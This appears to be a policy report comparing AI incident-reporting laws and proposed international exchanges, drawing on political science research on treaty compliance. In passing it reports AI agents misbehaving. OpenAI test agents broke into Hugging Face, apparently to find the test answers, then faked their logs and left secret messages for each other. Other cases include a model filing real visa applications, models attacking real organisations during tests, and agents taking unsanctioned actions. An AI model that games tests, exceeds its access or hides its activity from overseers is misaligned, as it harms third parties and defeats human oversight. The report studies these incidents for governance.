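*Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman, 2010) compares rules against insider trading in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. Countries with direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt the rules. Members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a forum where regulators spread good practice, were more likely to enforce them afterwards. An incident exchange resembles this forum, so it might do more to help officials apply a reporting law than to persuade a parliament to pass one. However,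 *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* attributes the spread of these laws to competition for investment, combined with differences in countries' electoral laws.

Repeated exchange can also build trust, provided that someone checks the reports. Without checks, an agency has no grounds for changing its mind about a partner. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agency thinks a foreign partner is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful partner's analysis survives checking 95% of the time, and a careless one's 60%. After five analyses have all survived, the agency should be about 91% sure that its partner is careful. If the sixth fails, its confidence should drop to 55%.

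Trust may do little to align the rules, though. An agency that trusts a foreign investigation can rely on it even if the two countries' laws differ. This makes the two regimes more interoperable, but it also removes one reason to change the laws.

Finally, leaving an exchange becomes harder as records accumulate, because a government that quits loses the other members' new reports and may have to reclassify its own. But it can usually stay and still write whatever laws it likes. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the aviation body ICAO but kept its own design rules for airliners. An exchange could share reports only with countries that adopt common rules, but fewer countries would then join. By Fearon's argument, those that did would also bargain harder over the terms.

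### Did the members already agree?

All these mechanisms would lead members of an exchange to have similar rules, but we would see the same thing if like-minded countries were the ones that joined.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raise this problem of *selection* against scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little enforcement. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts about as many mistakes at fifteen of their concerts as at fifteen in a rival district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

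Compliance therefore means little unless we know a treaty's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one of Downs and colleagues' hypothetical examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. One of their real examples is the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer. Most of the reductions in these gases came before governments ratified it.

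An incident exchange could look successful for the same reason. If it requires only reports that members already publish at home, they will all comply without changing what they do.

Enforcement matters less for getting countries to use a common report format than for getting them to report candidly. But selection can still make sharing seem to align formats more than it does, because countries whose forms are already similar have to change the least to join.

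### The IMF dispute

Political scientists have spent almost two decades trying to separate the effect of accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty from countries' reasons for accepting it. The article commits them not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw the commitment, and the Fund does not directly reward them for making it.

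In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories that were similar on the measured variables. Simmons proposed that signatories were protecting their reputations, because a government that breaks a public legal promise loses credibility with investors.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, and other countries in 76%. But the Fund generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years beforehand.

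Some of what leads a country to sign is hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. To allow for this, von Stein modelled two propensities together:

propensity to sign = measured causes + *μ*

propensity to restrict payments = measured causes + *ε*

Here *μ* and *ε* stand for all unmeasured factors. If they are unrelated, an ordinary comparison of signatories with other countries is fair. If a government's belief in open markets raises *μ* and lowers *ε*, the effect of that belief will look like an effect of the treaty in that comparison.

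The estimated correlation between *μ* and *ε* was −0.53 for signatories. After accounting for this correlation, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year after lifting restrictions, and made almost no difference from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because preparing to sign is demanding enough to deter those that would not comply.

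Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Governments that don't expect to comply stay out partly because breaking the promise later would harm them, so we should expect screening if the promise has force. They also objected to the statistics. One variable in von Stein's model switched on only after a country had signed, so it identified signatories perfectly, which leaves a model of this type without valid estimates. When Simmons and Hopkins ran the model with the hidden correlation set to zero, the first-year effect was about 14 points, compared with 10 when they let it vary. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement, most of which came from other modelling choices.

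They then tried to match each of 66 signatories, observed from four years before signing to one year after, with a similar six-year period in which a country did not sign, chosen from 1,634 candidates. The two had to have the same average record of restrictions and similar chances of signing, given their economies and signs of political will such as membership of the world trade system. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good match. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

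Matching cannot correct for things that nobody measured. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an American experiment on telephoning voters. Two researchers took people who were on the list to be phoned but never received a call, and matched them with people who were not on the list. Turnout differed by 5.6%, although nobody had phoned either group.

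Braumoeller and colleagues returned to a model that allows for hidden factors, but loosened its assumptions about how those factors behave. They estimated that signing made countries 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. Countries that had not signed would have had to change almost twice as much, by 10.5 points, so there was also screening, with the countries that signed having less to change. Warren and co-authors found that compliance also depended on whether the government had shifted to the left or the right since signing.

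The unadjusted gap between signatories and other countries was 50 points. The treaty may account for as much as half of that gap or very little of it, depending on the method. A modest, lasting effect of around 6 points seems most believable, because that estimate allows for hidden factors and avoids the fault in von Stein's model.

An incident exchange would probably affect its members' rules less than Article VIII does. Article VIII is a permanent legal promise that investors can monitor, whereas most exchanges are voluntary and confidential, so a member that changes its rules risks little damage to its reputation. Some of the effect could come before a country joins, however. Simmons and Hopkins argue that changes a country makes in preparation for signing a treaty should count as effects of the treaty. By the same reasoning, if a country built a national reporting system to qualify for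 the nuclear exchange, that system would count as an effect of the exchange.

### Which came first?

The historical cases can't settle the matter, but they do show whether events happened in the order that the claim requires.

| Field | Which came first | Did rivals appear? | Could they use each other's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation accidents | Shared rules, 25 years before the shared database | No rival exchange between states | Not applicable, since national databases feed ICAO's |
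| Nuclear power | Shared reports, about 16 years before the safety treaty | Operators built a separate exchange, but for different users | Only partly, because operators keep their reports private |
| Medicines | Shared reports, decades before the common format | Large separate databases, which cooperate | Yes, though with many duplicates |
| Banking | Separate national rules, then a common format | The EU has its own system | Partly, if banks translate their reports |
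| Software flaws | A shared list, then reporting laws that differ | Yes, in China and Europe | Yes, for flaws with a CVE number |

In nuclear power and medicines, shared reports came before common rules, but the Chernobyl accident also contributed to the nuclear rules, and drug companies' commercial interests contributed to the rules on medicines. In software, common reporting laws did not follow shared reports.

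These five systems also all lasted long enough to have a history. Exchanges that collapsed early are missing, and their members may have disagreed most. The table better supports a narrower claim, that separate systems can usually read each other's records if they have kept a common number or format. Banking's format is too new to test even this narrower claim.

### The case for several systems

A single system may not be in everyone's interest, because if it fails, all its users are affected at once. This nearly happened with CVE in 2025.

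Early categories can also be wrong. Nobody can list in advance every way a new technology will fail, so analysts will file the unexpected cases under "other", where they are hard to find. By the time people notice the missing categories, the old list may be very hard to replace. With several reporting systems, people can try different categories and copy the ones that work.

A second record makes manipulation easier to spot. Recorded Future noticed suspicious delays in China's vulnerability list by comparing it with the American one. Influence over a shared system can also shift without bad intent, as it did with ICAO's taxonomy.

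However, splitting reports among separate systems makes hidden faults harder to detect. Suppose a fault causes an average of ten incidents a year worldwide, and analysts notice a pattern once they have seen four in the same year. If every report goes to one system, its analysts have a 99% chance of noticing. If the reports are spread evenly over five systems that don't share records, the analysts at each have a 14% chance, and the chance that at least one group notices is 54%. Any group that notices must then warn the others. (These figures assume that incidents occur independently, so yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution.)

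More data also contains more coincidences, so analysts running the single system might wait for six reports instead of four. They would still have a 93% chance of noticing.

Separate databases can get most of the benefit of pooling by using a common number for each incident and a few common labels, while keeping their own categories, staff and budgets. They should keep the original description of each incident, as the medicines format keeps the doctor's own words, so that analysts can reclassify old cases when the categories improve. These steps don't solve the problem of different reporting thresholds, because a country that doesn't require a report may have no record to share.

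### A study that could find the effect

To find out whether an exchange changes its members' rules, a researcher would need to compare members with countries that were equally keen to join but could not yet do so. Suppose 24 countries apply to a new exchange that has the staff to connect only 12 of them in its first three years. If the organisers choose those 12 by lot, the 12 still waiting are a fair comparison group.

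Before the draw, and again three years later, legal experts would read 100 invented incident descriptions, most of them borderline. For each country they would decide whether the law requires a report, which category applies, and whether the authority could rely on a foreign analysis. The similarity of two countries is the share of these questions to which their rules give the same answer. There are 66 pairs of countries among the 12 members and another 66 among the 12 still waiting. The effect of the exchange is

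(change in average similarity among members) − (change in average similarity among waiting countries).

If members went from 50% to 65% and waiting countries from 50% to 58%, the exchange would have added 7 points.

Each country belongs to 11 of the pairs in its group, so the pairs are not independent observations. The researcher could account for this by repeating the draw thousands of times on a computer and counting how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. With only 24 countries, a small effect would be hard to detect. Waiting countries might also copy the exchange's published categories, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. And the draw would miss any changes that countries had made to qualify. The experts could also check laws unrelated to incidents. If members' laws converged just as much there, something other than the exchange would probably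 be responsible.

Holzinger and colleagues come closest to measuring whether rules converge. They compared 276 pairs of countries policy by policy and found that average similarity rose from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 2000. But they inferred communication from membership of international bodies that also do many other things. They argued that selection, where like-minded countries join the same bodies, was not a serious problem because governments can want the same policy without already having it. That is reasonable, but it does not rule out selection. There is some evidence that selection matters for regulators' networks, since *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* (Bach and Newman, 2014) stresses the role of domestic politics in which jurisdictions join.

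Simmons and Hopkins offer the best model for building a comparison group when drawing lots is politically impossible, but they studied payment restrictions, and none of these studies examines an incident exchange. Organisers of a new exchange could make such a study possible by recording every applicant's rules before the first report arrives. This is much harder to do for an exchange that has been running for decades.

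## How far apart are the rules on reporting AI incidents?

Any exchange of AI incident reports will have to connect laws that already differ on what counts as an incident and who must report it. As of December 2026, the European Union, California and China have reporting requirements that can apply to AI developers. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | New York | China |
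|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, and the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | California's definition | Harm to networks or data above set levels |
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Network operator |
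| To whom | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace authorities, or the sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure |
| First deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
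| Near misses | No | No | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | No |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each country, or €15 million or 3% of turnover for systems under the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

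The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of these models can comply with Article 55. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for these models. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

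California's law, SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law sets this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
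- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only deception can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face the penalties described in Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

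New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also derives from the California law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

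China has no general law on AI incidents. Its cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, cover anyone who runs a network or provides services over one, including AI companies. Operators must report incidents above set levels, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Under separate rules from 2023, providers of generative AI must also report illegal content they discover.

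Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of one of its most capable models and that somebody died as a result. It must report to New York by 4 March and to the AI Office by 11 March. California's deadline is 16 March, or 2 March if more lives are in imminent danger. New York could receive the report twelve days before California, although both states define the incident in the same words.

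### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but so far it covers almost nothing. In July the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. Those rules, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

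Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept the Act's general start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the duty as applicable since August, even for AI in regulated products, where it had been due to start later.

However, the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the test for which systems are high-risk is in the postponed sections. The amended Act also leaves out systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their designs change significantly afterwards, though providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a plain reading, a company whose recruitment software seriously harms someone today probably doesn't have to report it under Article 73. A court could read the text differently, since legislators postponed some chapters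 but not the one containing Article 73.

A company that wanted to report an incident anyway would have had trouble finding out how. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the European Commission had not published its final guidance by mid-2026, and that only a few member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models is further along. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission published a reporting template that November. *Article 113* delayed only the fines, which could be imposed from 2 August 2026. Under the July amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. This partly answers an objection in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework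 for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) that reports went to different parts of the EU system and nobody had a mandate to combine them.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026. They had gained unauthorised access to the internet and were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

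Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of California's four categories clearly do not apply. The agents did not injure anyone, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury". Legislators probably added those words by amendment, since a California State Assembly analysis says amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

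The deception category is harder to dismiss. Independent investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left secret messages for each other. The exemption for tests covers only those designed to bring out this kind of deceit, and OpenAI seems to have been testing hacking skill. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law provides no measure of this, so reasonable officials could disagree. The investigators' report came out in late August, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs at the hearing.

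OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI, which cites a video from the Commission. It probably did so because of the wording of the code of practice, which it has signed. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and it is hard to show that a break-in of this kind seriously harmed health, property or infrastructure. But the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks. OpenAI may also have sent the notice out of caution or to stay on good terms with its regulator, so the notice doesn't prove that the law required it.

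The next table applies the other rules to the same event, including some that were not in force at the time.

| Rule | Words that decide the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | Not reportable, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same words | Probably not reportable, if New York follows California's reading |
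| EU Article 73 | "High-risk AI systems" | Not reportable, because the agents were not a high-risk system |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Serious harm in the Act, cyberattacks in the code | OpenAI notified the authorities, though it is unclear whether it had to |
| China's cybersecurity rules | The operator of the damaged network reports | Outside their reach, but in a similar case inside China the duty would fall on the platform, not the AI developer |
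| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls | Very likely a control incident, but reporting is voluntary |

China's rules also differ in who reports incidents, which a comparison of definitions alone would miss. If one country collects reports from victims and another from developers, each will have only part of the information.

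The laws also leave it unclear how to count an attack like this one, which about 700 agents joined. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether repeated failures of one system are one incident or many. The count matters most when each failure is minor. Gomez and co-authors found that neither California nor the EU has a way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, in a comparison summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) similarly criticises the EU's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. Its example is German fuel stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to each other until prices rose, although no single algorithm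 had malfunctioned.

It is also not known how well companies follow the California law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general is investigating the breach anyway, so the state can learn about it without a mandatory report.

### Why New York took California's definition

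New York has in effect copied California twice. SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours if they demonstrably raised the risk of a mass disaster. These included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of its controls. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with the same deadline and almost the same categories of incident.

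California then enacted SB 53 with its narrower definition. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text adopted California's definition but kept the 72-hour deadline from the earlier version.

Influence also ran the other way. When SB 53 became law, the law firm O'Melveny noted that its approach closely resembled the New York bill's. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

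Technology companies had lobbied Hochul to scale back the New York bill, and they generally preferred one set of state rules to several. State officials also had a reason to align their laws, because Congress and the White House were considering overriding state AI laws. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought aligned laws in two large states would better withstand such an override. Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

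Lobbying seems the better explanation of why New York reopened a bill it had already passed. It explains less well why the two sides settled on this wording, since the companies would have been happy with something weaker and the bill's sponsors wanted something stronger. SB 53 was the only frontier AI law that any American state had enacted, and the companies were already preparing to comply with it, so it was an obvious place to settle, much as a round number is in other negotiations. Both lobbying and this focal effect were probably at work, but nobody can tell from a single case how much each contributed.

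It also helped that New York had little to lose by copying. The same handful of companies would report to both states, and neither state's industry gained an advantage over the other's. Garrett and Weingast expect a focal point to work under these conditions. Illinois followed too, but it had the same reasons to do so, so its example adds little evidence.

By matching SB 53, New York gave up a definition that could cover some near misses. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, says SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 covered models acting without a user's request, which is a fair description of what happened. New York's original wording was similar enough that it might have covered the breach too.

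### What Washington and Canberra have proposed

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Congress has passed no law requiring these reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

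A day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can qualify whether or not it harms outsiders. An attack in which a person tricks the agent into misbehaving doesn't qualify, because the guidance is meant to identify failures that come from the AI system itself. The guidance defines near misses separately, and companies can report them to the same agencies.

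This definition covers the visa applications, which neither California nor New York would count, since nobody was injured. It also covers many more events. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions in ten test runs. An authority that receives reports only of deaths and injuries would see very few events and would miss many small failures like these.

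Australia may also require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, under national standards proposed by its government, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026). The proposal was at the consultation stage in September 2026, so its definition of these incidents could still change.

### What other countries have

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions in this position, counting the EU as one, and looked for rules in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in all four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and most of the binding laws did not define general-purpose AI.

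Incident reports in these jurisdictions mostly go through channels that governments built for other purposes. A bank, for example, might have to report an AI failure because it must report any serious operational failure. Jupille and colleagues' account of institutional choice would predict this, since officials turn first to an institution they already have. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI-specific reports. The study is consistent with their claim because many countries have reporting duties that can cover an AI incident without naming AI.

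Such borrowed duties usually fall on the organisation that uses an AI system. If a model gives dangerous advice in a bank, a hospital and a school, three authorities may each receive a report from the organisation using it but none from the developer.

### Where the regimes diverge

The rules differ most in their legal definitions and thresholds, the first of the four layers of interoperability. American states have moved closer together on these, while the new federal guidance has moved away from them. The EU and California are further apart than their lists of harms suggest, because, as Gomez and co-authors point out, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the AI Act. An infringement of fundamental rights is reportable in the EU, but under SB 53 it is reportable only if it comes with one of the four critical incidents.

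Data formats should be easier to reconcile, because officials can change reporting templates without a legislature's approval. The templates still differ in their fields and dates, but the European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that it wants to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

Governments have few ways to share incident reports with each other. California officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments. EU authorities may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only after agreeing on confidentiality arrangements with its government. A California official who received an urgent report about a model used across Europe would have no routine way to send it to the EU's AI Office.

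The last layer is reliance, where California has made an unusual concession. Its officials can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows those standards then complies with SB 53, so it could satisfy the state by reporting to the federal government. The EU similarly limits duplicate reports where another EU law, such as the one on medical devices, already requires one. Neither concession covers reports to foreign regulators, so a report to California does not replace one to the EU, or vice versa.

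These regimes differ, but for now they are not rivals. A developer can comply with the EU's rules and all three state laws at once, and EU officials could understand everything in a Californian report. Apart from Newsom's appeal to other states, there is little sign that governments are competing to get others to adopt their rules. The Chinese rules differ more, but they mainly concern damage to networks, so they are a poor substitute for a law on AI developers.

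The regimes are also under little pressure to merge. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so strict EU AI rules need not spread as EU privacy rules did. Incident reports are paperwork of this kind, and one more form costs little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a company may prefer several narrow duties to a single broad one.

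Countries still writing their laws will have more influence on whether rivalry develops. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied. If the two countries take their definitions of an incident from different sources, a failure that affects users in both could count as an incident in only one.

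## Who is trying to build the common AI incident exchange?

As of December 2026, at least nine projects are candidates to become the common place for reporting AI incidents across companies or borders. Three are running, but two of them rely mostly on news stories and the third serves a handful of large developers. The rest are drafts, plans or diplomatic promises.

Together, these bodies handle emergency warning, learning from failures, and standard-setting. Standard-setting requires agreement on what people should report, when, and in what words, but it doesn't require any reports. Two bodies can cover the same incidents without competing if they do different jobs.

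| Candidate | Main job | What it would take in, and from whom | Who can read it | Who is missing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Learning | News and public submissions | Anyone | Companies' internal records | Running |
| OECD monitor and framework | Learning and standards | News, plus a form with 29 criteria for others to use | Anyone | China is not an OECD member | Monitor running, form published |
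| Frontier Model Forum | Learning | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, from its members | Members | Chinese developers | Running |
| SAFE | Learning | Security incidents and some near misses, from any organisation that joins | Members, with some findings public | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Draft |
| SAFA | Standards | Rules for incident reports by frontier developers | Undecided | Meta and many open-model developers, at first | Planned |
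| US–China channel | Warning | No public details | The two governments | Everyone else | Announced |
| Singapore's pilot | Learning | Incidents in shared categories, from countries that volunteer | Undecided | No settled membership | Proposed |
| Paris declaration | Warning and learning | Serious cyber and control incidents, from states and companies | Undecided | United States, China, Google, Meta | Signed, no mechanism |
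| Manchester Compact | Standards | Principles on disclosing risks and incidents | Undecided | Depends on the G20 | Planned for 2027 |

### The public record

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because AI, unlike aviation and nuclear power, had no common record of its failures. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit McGregor helped found, runs the database.

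The OECD's monitor tracks similar incidents with less human labour, using software to find and sort news stories about them. In February 2025, the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* added a form. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing at the time.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the database's founder, writes that it helped lay the foundations of the OECD framework, which then prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at ISO. McGregor has an interest in this account, but the first half holds up. The OECD drew its criteria from four sources: the database, the OECD's own monitor, its portal on product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. The framework therefore drew on the database but was not modelled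 on it alone.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. The EU's AI Act had already given European standards bodies a reason to work on incident reporting, so the OECD framework may have influenced the content of their work more than their decision to start it.

The OECD form has a head start as a common vocabulary for describing AI incidents. The European Commission wants to align its guidance with the OECD's work, and a government drafting a law can copy the form for free. But like FIRE, the common format for banks, the form does not give governments anywhere to send confidential reports, even though anyone can use it.

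McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would keep their own incident databases and link them in a network. The word "Collaborative" in the nonprofit's name referred to that plan. Eight years later, the network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

McGregor now advises governments to start with security incidents and to label them clearly as such. Governments have shared information about software flaws for decades, but collecting evidence of harm is more contentious because the evidence can help people sue. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and begin with voluntary reporting.

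The advice is politically sensible, but following it would leave out a large part of what McGregor's database records. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager to attempt suicide, a security team may have nothing to investigate because nobody has broken into anything.

### SAFE, the security industry's proposal

The most detailed plan for an exchange comes from companies that mostly sell computing equipment, software and security. In July 2026, Nvidia and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for defending computer systems. The launch came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August the alliance's members published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which had just suffered the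 kind of incident that SAFE would collect.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to.

Companies would also report some near misses. The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", which closes a loophole, since several of the summer's break-ins began as tests. A company could explain that its agent mistook a real network for a simulated one, but would still have to report what the agent did.

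The member would then report in stages. It would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, a deadline that Cybersecurity Dive found in the draft. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Within 30 days it would publish a preliminary account of the facts, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented this, and within 90 days it would provide an update on repairs.

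These deadlines will look familiar to company lawyers. European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities, and American securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it material. Annex 13 gives aviation investigators 30 days to issue a preliminary report. The drafters may have copied these numbers or found them natural, but companies will probably accept them more readily than new ones.

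Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE was modelled on the ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but the two are only partly alike. Pilots and other individuals write to NASA, often about their own mistakes, while SAFE's reports would come mainly from organisations, whose lawyers can read them before they are sent. A pilot who reports to NASA also gets some protection from penalties, and SAFE has no equivalent. The 30-day public account resembles an accident inquiry more than anything in the ASRS.

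Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's prompts, its permissions and a log of the tools it used. Boitano compares the harness, the software through which an agent sees its surroundings and acts on them, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison fits when a SAFE member runs the agent. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the agents and had the harness, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own machines.

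OpenAI does not belong to the alliance. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that Anthropic and Google were also absent at its launch. If SAFE had been running in July, its rules would have bound the victim of the break-in but not the company whose agents carried it out.

Justin Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, writes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. If SAFE's four business days had started when Hugging Face detected the intrusion, a report would have been due on 22 July, a day after the public learned of it.

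Flores adds that Anthropic began checking its own logs only after OpenAI's disclosure, and then found that its models had also attacked real organisations during tests. This is perhaps the best argument for such an exchange, because one company's report led another to discover incidents it had missed. But OpenAI's disclosure was public, and Anthropic might never have learned of a confidential report to an exchange it had not joined.

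Flores was commenting on an article by Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who once filed an ASRS report after briefly entering controlled airspace without clearance. Accascina likes the idea of SAFE but objects that it gives no role to an international public body. Governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers", and no public institution with nothing to sell would play the role that NASA plays in ASRS. By the end of a pilot, the founding members' categories and habits would be hard to change.

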